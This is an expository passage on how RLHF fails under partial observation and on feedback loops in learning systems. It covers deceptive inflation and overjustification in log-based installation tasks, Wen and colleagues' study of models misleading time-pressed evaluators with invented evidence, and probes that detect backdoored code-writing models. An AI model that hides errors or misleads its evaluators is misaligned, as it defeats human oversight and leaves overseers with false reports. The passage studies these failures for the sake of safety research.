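The average true return of a policy $\pi$ is $J(\pi)$, and its average $G_{\text{obs}}$ is $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

Both $G_{\text{obs}}$ and the belief reward $\rho$ average the true value over a belief, but only $\rho$ was safe to optimise. The robot's belief takes its own actions into account, whereas the evaluator does not know which policy produced the log. Lang and colleagues note that if the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, $J_{\text{obs}}$ would equal $J$. Real evaluators learn what a silent log usually means from a mix of behaviour that training then changes.

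### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

An evaluator can be wrong about a run in either direction. The overestimation error is the amount by which the run looks better than it is, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it looks worse:

$$E^+(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) - G(\vec{s})), \qquad E^-(\vec{s}) = \max(0,\, G(\vec{s}) - G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s})).$$

A bar over either symbol marks the average over the runs that a policy produces. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures of a policy $\pi$, each relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

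- Deceptive inflation: $\pi$ has a higher average overestimation error, $\bar{E}^+(\pi) > \bar{E}^+(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and looks better, $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.
- Overjustification: $\pi$ has a lower average underestimation error, $\bar{E}^-(\pi) < \bar{E}^-(\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but is worse, $J(\pi) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

"Deceptive" here describes a policy that raises its score while giving the evaluator a falsely favourable picture, and doesn't imply that the system intends to deceive. Overjustification is less familiar, because informing the evaluator is normally good. In the paper's example, a doctoral student has one hour a week with a supervisor. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report on last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it to make a good impression and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

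Their main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that each state always produces the same observation, although several states may share one. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that is truly optimal but not optimal according to RLHF, and let $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ be optimal according to RLHF but not truly optimal. Then, relative to $\pi^*$, $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ shows deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both.

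For any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$. The policy $\pi^*_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than $\pi^*$, so its $\bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$ must be larger. It must therefore have more overestimation ($\bar{E}^+$), which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation ($\bar{E}^-$), which is overjustification.

The theorem therefore does little more than classify the ways in which RLHF can go wrong under partial observation. It does not show how often RLHF goes wrong or how much value is lost. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which the optimal policy itself looks better than it is, so high overestimation does not prove a fault. They acknowledge that people do not choose according to the formula above, but they expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. The result also applies to methods that train directly on comparisons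 without a separate reward model, because they too optimise $G_{\text{obs}}$.

### A silent log and a failed installation

In their first example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try with a command that discards error messages.

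Installing the driver is worth 1, and installing CUDA is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further $r$ from the evaluator's total, with $r$ set to 1 in the tests. The total is therefore 1 for stopping after the driver, 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure and −5 for a hidden one.

Stopping and hiding a failure produce the same log, which contains a success message for the driver and nothing about CUDA. If the evaluator sees this log and assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure, it values the log at $1 - 6p_H$. At $p_H = 0.5$ the value is −2, which is too low for an agent that stopped and too high for one that hid a failure.

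The payoffs give the following expected returns for two combinations of suspicion and chance of success:

| After the driver | True return (success 50%) | As it looks (suspicion 50%) | True return (success 10%) | As it looks (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

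When the agent has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to try and to log any errors. RLHF instead selects a policy that hides errors, which looks one point better to the evaluator but is half a point worse. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5. RLHF would select honest logging only if the evaluator rated a silent log below a visible failure. This requires $1 - 6p_H < -4$, so $p_H$, the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure, would have to exceed 5/6.

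Making the evaluator more suspicious does not always solve the problem. If an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a very suspicious evaluator takes the lack of further log output as a sign of hidden errors, so RLHF selects the attempt, which will probably fail but whose log shows that nothing was hidden. This behavior is called overjustification. With a less suspicious evaluator, RLHF would again select the policy that hides errors. For any chance of success above zero but below one third, RLHF cannot arrive at the right policy at any level of suspicion, because hiding errors produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, and so always looks better.

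In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then choose to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally produces no message, so it looks the same as no attempt. The agent can also request a long log, which proves success but annoys the evaluator. Compared with stopping after Python, installing NumPy is worth 5 if it succeeds without the log, 4 if it succeeds with the log, and −1 if it fails.

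When installation has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to install quietly, which is worth 2 on average. If the evaluator believes a silent log means a 90% chance of success, they value silence at 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to stop after Python, which guarantees that score. If the evaluator puts the chance at 10%, they value silence at only 0.5, and RLHF trains the agent to produce the long log, which has a true expected value of 1.5, less than the 2 from installing quietly.

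Lang and colleagues also trained reward functions on the choices of simulated evaluators while varying the level of belief and the penalty. In the CUDA task, the policy switched exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy task, it did so in all but four settings.

### What remains ambiguous when the evaluator's beliefs are known

The problem arises partly because standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator sees everything. A better algorithm could take the evaluator's beliefs into account. If the evaluator concluded from the log that the installation had succeeded, the algorithm would attribute the approval to a successful installation rather than to what actually happened.

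Theorem 5.2 gives the limit of this correction. Let the algorithm know the evaluator's beliefs exactly and have unlimited comparisons. Then the return functions that fit the feedback are those of the form

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma},$$

where $c$ is a harmless constant. The matrix $\mathbf{B}$ turns the returns of all runs into the evaluator's expected return for each log, and its kernel, $\ker \mathbf{B}$, contains the changes to the returns that average out to zero for every log. The matrix $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ adds up state rewards into returns, and its image, $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$, contains the changes that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of the two sets the ambiguity.

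The ambiguity is dangerous in the CUDA task because a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely on seeing that message. An algorithm could then add 1,000 points to success with suppressed errors and subtract 1,000 from success with normal logging without changing any predicted choice. A policy optimised for this return function would suppress errors, even though the algorithm modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

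In the NumPy task, the ambiguity disappears. The evaluator still cannot distinguish a quiet success from no attempt, but other logs provide the missing value indirectly. The evaluator's comparison of an immediate failure with doing nothing gives the change in return caused by failing. Subtracting that change from the return of a visible failure after Python gives the value of stopping after Python. That value and the evaluator's verdict on the silent log together determine the value of a quiet success.

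Lang and colleagues tested standard RLHF against a version that models the evaluator's beliefs in four cases:

| Task | Chance of success | Belief on seeing a silent log | Standard RLHF | Beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, log errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install, log errors | Stop | Stop |
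| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Install, long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three, the CUDA task with a 10% chance of success, to luck, because the feedback left the return function ambiguous there too. The simulated evaluator followed their formula exactly, and the algorithm received the evaluator's true choice probabilities, so the tests are stronger evidence for the mathematics than for how well the method would work with people.

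Theorem 5.2 supports the argument about general causes more strongly than the eyes-closed robot does, because a designer with the right reward for each state and a correct world model could in principle remove the robot's fault. In the CUDA task, the comparisons do not contain the information needed to distinguish a good return function from a bad one, so even a more competent designer would have to change what the evaluator sees or bring in assumptions from elsewhere. It is an open question how many real tasks resemble the CUDA case and how many resemble the NumPy case.

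### An experiment with human evaluators and a challenge to it

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect with real people. Time was the main limit on their evaluators. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 native English speakers, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right, far less than it takes to read a text of that length carefully. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

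The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters. For the questions, they used two reward models in turn, one trained on human judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest of the available tests, which numbered 34 on average. The researchers chose this rule to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

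Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The last column below covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
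| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless. After training, the model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, in one case a set of economic statistics. Its faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

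These figures fit deceptive inflation well, but there is now serious doubt about the training set-up that produced them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, 2026) reviewed the code and reported major bugs, which in their view made the set-up unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one of the three settings and found no support there for the original claims. Wen has defended the set-up as realistic.

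The critics dispute that this experiment showed ordinary RLHF producing a model that misleads people, though they do not dispute that optimising for human approval gives a system an incentive to do so. If they are right, the human ratings still show that time-pressed evaluators can increasingly approve wrong answers from a model that has learned to exploit a flawed reward, but not that a properly implemented reward model leads to such exploitation. The other two settings need the same correction and new human evaluation before anyone can cite the percentages as typical of RLHF.

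### Checking some cases in full

The most direct remedy is to let the evaluator see more. Full observation takes a lot of effort, so designers would have to reserve it for some cases. In the cleaning example, suppose an inspector counts the real messes in a random share $q$ of the runs, and that count replaces the camera's score. Closing the eyes then scores $-50q$ on average, against $-10$ for cleaning, so cleaning scores better if the inspector checks more than one run in five.

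The share of hidden failures that the evaluator must inspect depends on the payoffs. In the CUDA task with 50% suspicion, the evaluator values a hidden failure at −2 without an inspection and −5 with one. Hiding stops being attractive when the average of these values, weighted by how often the evaluator inspects, drops below −4, the value of a visible failure. The evaluator would have to inspect more than two thirds of hidden failures, because the penalty for hiding is so small compared with the loss from failing openly. A heavier penalty for concealment would reduce the number of inspections needed, but it would have to apply to cases where the evaluator has seen what happened, not to silence as such.

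Amodei and colleagues propose using detailed checks to learn when quick ones are reliable. In their example, a cleaning robot only occasionally receives its true reward, a detailed human evaluation. It could learn from these evaluations that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the reward well, and later that looking for visible dirt is an even quicker substitute. They expect such a robot to avoid sweeping dirt under the rug, because the user's reaction would then no longer predict the true reward and the robot would lose a quick source of useful feedback. This expectation holds only if the occasional detailed evaluations would reveal the dirt.

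Some tasks have no such check. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture. The evaluator can read every line but may not be competent to judge whether the proof is correct. They treat this as a separate problem from a restricted view, but it affects the feedback in the same way, because the evaluator again scores the proof on whether it seems correct.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

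When evaluators cannot be given a full view, designers could try to correct for this, as in the four test cases. The belief matrices in those cases were small, and the one for the CUDA task covered five possible logs and eight possible runs. Nobody could write down such a matrix for a software agent whose logs run to thousands of lines, and people don't hold beliefs as probabilities over complete runs anyway. Beliefs also differ between evaluators.

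Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, a small mistake in the belief matrix causes an error in the return function that is at most proportional to the mistake. If the ambiguity is not zero, a return function that fits the feedback perfectly can still be wrong. In one of their examples, some of these functions lead to worse policies than ignoring the evaluator's partial view would.

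Lang and Forré replace beliefs about runs with beliefs about features, such as how clean or how tidy the office is. A run $\xi$ contains each feature $i$ to a degree $\lambda_i(\xi)$, the evaluator gives it a weight $w_i$, and the true return is the weighted sum. On seeing an observation $o$, the evaluator believes that the feature is present to a degree $\epsilon_i(o)$ and scores accordingly:

$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, w_i, \qquad G_{\mathcal{O}}(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, w_i.$$

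If the designers know the evaluator's degrees of belief, each observation gives them one equation for the weights, and they can solve for the weights if the observations vary enough. A polished floor might suggest to an evaluator that the office is both clean and tidy. If every observation raised both beliefs by the same amount, the designers could learn only the sum of the two weights from the feedback, and they could not use that sum to score a robot that cleans without tidying. Formally, the ambiguity disappears when the believed feature combinations span all the combinations that can occur.

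Assumptions about the evaluator's values can substitute for missing observations. In one toy example, a robot hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the evaluator looks at the grid from below, so a press in the upper row looks the same as its mirror image in the lower row. Feedback alone is compatible with a reward of 1 for one press and −1 for the other, since the two cancel out in the evaluator's expectation. Assuming that the evaluator does not care about the orientation of the scene removes this ambiguity, because both presses must then have the same value. That assumption is safe for a button. For the CUDA task, the equivalent would be to assume that hiding errors is never worth extra points, and a designer would have to think of it in advance.

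Lang and Forré also show that the model of the evaluator can use different features from the evaluator's own, as long as a linear map can translate the model's features into the evaluator's in a way that fits the evaluator's beliefs. They suggest taking the features from the internal representations of large pretrained models, and cite research that has found linear maps from such representations to concepts people can interpret. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this proposal.

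Learning the evaluator's beliefs from the feedback itself would also be hard, because an evaluator who approves of a silent log may think that the installation succeeded, or may suspect that it failed and not mind. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a person's choices cannot reveal both what the person values and how the person chooses without further assumptions. Evidence about beliefs therefore has to come from another source, such as asking evaluators what they think happened before asking how much they like it.

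### Asking the system what it knows

In all these examples the agent has information that the evaluator lacks. For instance, the agent that discards an error message has received the error. If the evaluator could question the agent and rely on its answers, much of the partial observability would disappear, along with the need to model human beliefs. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of obtaining such answers and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Lang and colleagues still considered it unsolved in 2024.

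The obvious method is to train the system to answer questions on cases where people can check the answers. A system could answer "did the installation fail?" by reporting either what happened or what the evaluator would conclude from the log. The two answers are the same whenever the evaluator's conclusion is right, so training on those cases rewards both equally. They differ when the log is misleading, which is when the evaluator needed an answer. Adding some fully inspected cases would penalise answers based on the log alone. The system could still learn to report what the evaluator would conclude after a full inspection, which does not help with questions that an inspection cannot settle, such as whether a difficult proof is correct.

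Querying a model's beliefs also requires a way to translate them into human concepts, as Lang and colleagues point out. This is a problem because a system's internal representation of a computer or an office may not divide the world up as people do. Belief models need a similar translation between the features of a model and those of a person.

Some researchers try to read the answer from a model's internal activity instead of its words. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, on a model that several of them had earlier trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe scored 99.3% at picking out the flawed programs, where guessing would score 50%. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version on incorrect programs from a model they had trained themselves, and it did little better than guessing.

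The model with the trigger had learned two distinct modes of behaviour, and the probe could detect which one was active. A small model that writes a wrong program because it cannot solve the problem may contain no trace of the error for a probe to find. Wen and colleagues' result fits this explanation, but it would also fit a probe that missed knowledge the model had. Their model also came from the training set-up that Chandna and colleagues have since questioned. A fair test of elicitation needs cases in which the system demonstrably has the information, as the installation agent does when it receives an error message and discards it.

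## Feedback loops that run through a system's own data

In the CUDA example, the evaluator's log was incomplete, but the same things were always missing from it. In many deployed systems, what is missing depends on the system's own decisions. A bank, for example, learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. The system is then trained on these records, which affect its next decisions.

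### How prominence earns more prominence

For their example of a system that prints popular advertisements in larger type, Amodei and colleagues cite Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, who analyse ad placement in Microsoft's search engine Bing. For each advertisement $i$ that could appear in position $p$ after a search $x$, a statistical model estimates the probability of a click, $q_{i,p}(x)$. The placement engine multiplies this estimate by the advertiser's bid $b_i$ to get a score,

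$$r_{i,p}(x) = b_i\, q_{i,p}(x),$$

and picks the layout with the highest total. Advertisements that clear a minimum score, the reserve, can appear in the main column, where users are more likely to notice them. Others go in the sidebar. The resulting clicks become training data for the model that estimates the next click probabilities.

The model has data on each advertisement's position, so in principle it can correct for the extra clicks that a good position brings. The loop starts when this correction is incomplete and the model attributes some of those extra clicks to the advertisement itself.

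Such loops can form without anyone intending them. *Machine Learning* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014), a Google paper on the hidden maintenance costs of learning systems, warns of loops between separate components. In an example quoted in a blog post on the paper, *Machine Learning* (2016), one component predicts how often readers will click on a news headline and another sets the headline's font size. If the second component starts using the click rate as an input, the two begin to reinforce each other.

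A small model shows when such a loop runs away. Two equally good advertisements compete, and one of them has a share $s$ of the clicks. The system sets prominence according to popularity, so that the share in the next round is

$$s' = \frac{s^a}{s^a + (1-s)^a}.$$

The exponent $a$ measures how strongly the system responds to popularity. Dividing $s'$ by $1 - s'$ shows that each round raises the odds to the power $a$, so it multiplies their logarithm by $a$.

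With $a = 2$, the log-odds double each round. An advertisement that starts with 51% of the clicks rises to 52%, 54%, 58%, 65%, 78%, 93% and, in the seventh round, about 99.4%. With $a = 1$, every share stays where it is, so an accidental lead becomes permanent. With $a = 1/2$, a share of 90% falls to 75%, then to 63%, and approaches 50%.

Now suppose that the first advertisement is better and would get $k$ times as many clicks as the other at equal prominence. Writing $L$ for the log-odds of its share,

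$$L' = \ln k + aL.$$

If $a$ is below 1, the log-odds settle at $\ln k/(1-a)$. At $a = 1/2$, an advertisement that is twice as good ends up with 80% of the clicks, compared with 67% at equal prominence. The loop exaggerates its lead but keeps the order correct. At $a = 1$, the better advertisement eventually gets all the clicks, however small its advantage. At $a = 2$, an advertisement that is twice as good wins only if it starts with more than a third of the clicks. Below a third, its share shrinks toward zero, and the click data then don't show that it was better.

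### An urn model of police patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past incidents to decide where to send officers. It models the software as an urn of red and black balls, which stand for recorded incidents in districts A and B. Each day the police draw a ball, send their one officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, which happens with probability $\lambda_A$ or $\lambda_B$ depending on the district, they add another ball of the same colour. The mix of balls is the estimate of where crime occurs, and it also sets the odds of where the officer goes next.

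When the two districts have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run share of red balls is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. The share therefore may not reflect the equal crime rates. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely.

When the crime rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the second district, with probability 1. The expected number of new balls is proportional to $\lambda_A n_A$ for A and $\lambda_B n_B$ for B, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the current numbers of balls. Past records therefore amplify the difference in crime rates. The same thing happens in the share model with $a = 1$ when one advertisement is slightly better.

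This result describes the long-run limit, which the system may take a very long time to approach. In a large urn that starts evenly split, the number of balls for B has to grow about 31 billion-fold ($9^{11}$) before B gets 90% of the patrols. The shift is faster when the difference in crime is larger. It is also faster when old records are discarded, because new ones then carry more weight. PredPol, a commercial program used in Los Angeles and other American cities, discards old records in this way.

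Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with data from Oakland, California, removing each ball with a probability of 1% per round. They compared the two districts with the most recorded drug incidents, which had 609 and 379. Estimated drug use in these districts was 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share rose to 100%.

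Residents' calls to the police weaken the loop, because they arrive whether or not an officer is in the area. With calls and officers' discoveries weighted equally, the urn settles on a wrong but much less extreme answer. For the two Oakland districts, Ensign and colleagues' equation gives 59.9% instead of 56.7%. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime at its true rate.

Their correction is to discard some of the incidents that officers discover. If A gets 90% of the patrols, the police keep each incident found there with a probability of 10%, and each incident found in B with a probability of 90%. The expected additions are then

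$$0.9 \times \lambda_A \times 0.1 = 0.09\,\lambda_A \quad\text{and}\quad 0.1 \times \lambda_B \times 0.9 = 0.09\,\lambda_B,$$

which are in the same ratio as the crime rates. A police force could filter the incidents this way without access to the program's code. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the right shares, though with a lot of noise.

With equal crime rates and a 90–10 split of patrols, the filter throws away 82% of the discovered incidents. Weighting each incident in inverse proportion to the patrols in its district has the same aim and keeps them all. Both methods need some patrols in every district, and both correct only for where officers go. If officers record a smaller fraction of the crime in one district, or its residents call less often, the error remains, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then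 fail.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change the crime records but not the amount of crime. Some predictions also change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges applicants more interest if its model rates them as likely to default. The higher payments cause some of the defaults that the model predicted. Reweighting can't remove these defaults from the data, because they really happened.

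Perdomo and colleagues named this phenomenon performative prediction in 2020. If a model has parameters $\theta$, then $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss $\ell$ on the data that it helps to produce:

$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

A model is performatively optimal if it minimises this risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives the same model back:

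$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} E_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)].$$

The stable model is the best one for the data it has already caused, with that data held fixed, while the optimal model is the best one when each model is judged on the data it would cause.

Suppose the bank's borrowers are all alike and, if the model predicts a default rate $h$, the actual rate is $0.1 + 0.5h$. If the model predicts 10%, the actual rate is 15%. After retraining, the model predicts 15% and the actual rate rises to 17.5%. With further retraining, both rates approach 20%. At 20% the prediction matches the outcome, so the bank has no reason to suspect a fault, but the prediction causes half the defaults.

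Retraining converged here because each change in the prediction changed the outcome by only half as much. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) summarises Perdomo and colleagues' general condition for convergence, which applies to smooth, strongly convex losses. The data distribution must be insensitive to the model's parameters relative to the curvature of the loss (how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum). Each round of retraining then moves the model less than the one before.

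Other predictions prevent what they predict. In another of Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a hospital gives extra follow-up care to patients whom a model considers likely to be readmitted, and many of them stay well. A model retrained on these cases may rate similar patients as low-risk, so they lose the follow-up and fall ill again. If outcomes respond strongly enough to the predictions, the predictions swing further each time the model is retrained.

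Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. At the bank's stable point, the average squared error is 0.16. If the bank predicted no defaults, the actual default rate would be 10% and the squared error only 0.10. That prediction is wrong, but it is performatively optimal because it leads to fewer defaults, which makes outcomes easier to predict.

The performatively optimal model can be even worse. If the actual rate is $0.1 + 0.9h$, retraining leads to a prediction of 100%, and every borrower defaults. The squared error is then zero, so this model is both stable and optimal. Low prediction error is a proxy for what the bank wants, but here minimizing it produces the worst possible outcome. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar danger in medicine, where a prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction.

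### What a stable signal can and cannot settle

Hardt asks what retraining converges to when the model's influence is large. In his basic model, the average outcome for an item $x$ is $s(x) + \beta h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the current prediction and $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback. The term $s(x)$ is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. On a video site, for instance, watch time may depend partly on how good a video is and partly on how prominently the site shows it. Retraining with squared error and a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions gives

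$$h_{t+1}(x) = \frac{s(x) + \beta h_t(x)}{1 + \delta}.$$

Without the penalty, this is the equation for the log-odds of the two advertisements, with $\ln k$ as the stable signal and $a$ as the feedback. The predictions converge to $s(x)/(1 + \delta - \beta)$ if and only if $|\beta| < 1 + \delta$. A large enough penalty therefore makes the predictions converge, however strong the feedback is. The final predictions are the stable signal multiplied by a constant, so they are in the right order even though their size may be wrong.

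Hardt gives the example of a site where display ranking accounts for 90% of a click and item quality for 10%. Repeated retraining still settles on quality. With $\beta = 0.9$ and no penalty, each round reduces the influence of the starting point by a tenth, so removing 90% of it takes 22 rounds.

A designer can also work out the strength of the feedback, $\beta$, from three successive models. The bank's first three predictions were 10%, 15% and 17.5%. The second change is half the first, so $\beta = 0.5$, and the stable signal is $15\% - 0.5 \times 10\% = 10\%$. This method works even when retraining would not converge, but not if the economy changes between rounds.

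The right order depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. If it varies, each prediction settles at $s(x)/(1 - \beta(x))$ when there is no penalty. A video with a quality of 1.0 and feedback of 0.2 ends up at 1.25, while one with a quality of 0.6 and feedback of 0.8 ends up at 3.0. The worse video ranks higher, and further retraining does not correct this. The theorems also assume that every kind of item stays in the data, which is no longer true if a site stops showing a video. In most cases, they also assume unlimited data.

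The proofs have a more basic limit, because they require only that the stable signal does not depend on the model, and a constant measurement error meets that condition as well as quality does. If the residents of one district always report half as much of the crime they see as residents elsewhere do, retraining preserves that error along with the true difference in crime between districts.

### Language models trained on synthetic text

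Developers who train language models on text from the web increasingly face the same loop, since earlier models wrote some of that text. Hardt describes a language model by $P_t$, the probabilities that it gives to the next token after $t$ rounds. Let $P^*$ be the corresponding probabilities in real text. If a fraction $\lambda$ of each new training set comes from the previous model and the rest is real, then

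$$P_t - P^* = \lambda^t (P_0 - P^*).$$

With only 10% real text, the initial error still falls by half in about seven rounds. If the share of real text shrinks over time, the error still goes to zero as long as the shares add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and half of the initial error remains.

Developers may also keep all the text from earlier rounds. If they add the same amounts of real and synthetic text each round, and a fraction $f$ of the added text is real, the error after $t$ rounds falls in proportion to $t^{-f}$. With 10% real text, each halving of the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

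With no real text, the model in these equations neither improves nor deteriorates. Hardt cites experiments from 2024 in which models trained repeatedly on their own output did deteriorate, a result known as model collapse. The equations leave out sampling error, which can explain part of the difference. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is missing from a random sample of 1,000 words 37% of the time. If the next model learns its probabilities from that sample alone, the word never returns. Real text can restore the word, but developers have to be able to distinguish real text from model output. Even with real text, the model converges only to what people write, including their errors.

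### Models that judge their own outputs

Developers also use models to choose their own training data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal cycle in which a model generates data, selects the best of it, trains on the selection and evaluates the result, without continuous human supervision. Model judgement can work well in a single step. In one project the survey describes, a language model rated web pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on its ratings filtered the training text. Models trained on the filtered text improved by 12% and 24% on two standard tests. Those tests were not part of the selection process, so they could have revealed a failure.

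The danger in a closed cycle is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own kind of output above equally good alternatives. Suppose a model writes in two equally good styles, and the judge keeps answers in the first style 10% more often than answers in the second. Training on the kept answers multiplies the odds of the first style by 1.1 each round, so if it starts at 50% of answers, it reaches about 91% after 24 rounds.

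That calculation assumes that the judge doesn't change. If the model is its own judge and favours whichever style it uses more, its preference grows with each round. When the preference equals the current odds, the share model with $a = 2$ applies, and a style rises from 51% to 99.4% in seven rounds. In the first round, the judge keeps answers in that style only 4% more often, which a developer could easily miss when testing the judge. Experiments would have to measure how strongly real models favour their own style and whether retraining strengthens that preference.

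The cycle that Yang and colleagues describe can include separate critics, reward models and verifiers. A verifier that runs a program on test cases provides a stable signal because its result does not depend on the model's preferences. A second language model with the same preferences does not provide that stability.

### Randomised exploration and counterfactual estimates

Even large logs often cannot show what would have happened if a system had acted differently. Bottou and colleagues found that users clicked more often on the second advertisement in the main column of Bing's results when the top advertisement had a high predicted click rate (7.5% against 6.2%). But when they split the pages by the second advertisement's own predicted click rate, the relationship reversed in both groups. Users then clicked on the second advertisement less often when the top one had a high predicted rate,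 both where the second's own rate was predicted to be low (4.8% against 5.1%) and where it was predicted to be high (15.6% against 18.1%). The overall figures were probably misleading because people who are shopping click more on every advertisement. Other hidden causes could reverse the conclusion again.

Randomisation removes this uncertainty, because a random choice has no hidden cause in common with the click. If the engine makes choice $c_i$ with a known probability $P(c_i)$ and observes $y_i$ clicks, the average number of clicks under a different rule $P^*$ is approximately

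$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, \frac{P^*(c_i)}{P(c_i)}.$$

Suppose that over 100,000 searches the engine randomly gives the top position to advertisement A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time. A gets 9,000 clicks there and B gets 1,200. Dividing each count by that advertisement's probability gives an estimated 10,000 clicks if A were always shown there and 12,000 if B were, so B is better despite its much lower count.

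The estimate for B has a standard error of about 325 clicks. If B had appeared in only 0.1% of the searches, the standard error would have been about 3,250, more than the difference between the two advertisements. If B had never appeared, there would be no estimate. A system therefore most needs deliberate exploration when it has nearly settled on one option, even though exploration looks most wasteful then.

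To test the method on Bing, Bottou and colleagues multiplied the reserves for the main column by a random factor that was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. They used 22 million result pages collected over five weeks to estimate the effect of other reserve levels. The estimates closely matched the results from a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower. The randomisation slightly increased the number of advertisements in the main column but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue. The estimates quickly became less certain for reserves outside the range tested.

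The experiment was limited to single pages and by design left out later reactions by users and advertisers. Slow loops pass through those reactions. For advertisers, Bottou and colleagues propose estimating how bids would adjust to a small change in the system, but they write that they have not fully carried out the larger plan of covering all such loops. Exploration can also do far more harm than misplacing a few advertisements. For example, a hospital can't withdraw life-saving treatment at random to check its mortality model.

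### Fixed data from outside the loop

Amodei and colleagues suggest training a reward function in advance on data the agent has not influenced, then keeping it fixed. For example, an advertising company could pay people to rate the relevance of advertisements shown at equal size and train its reward function on those ratings. Later clicks would not affect the objective.

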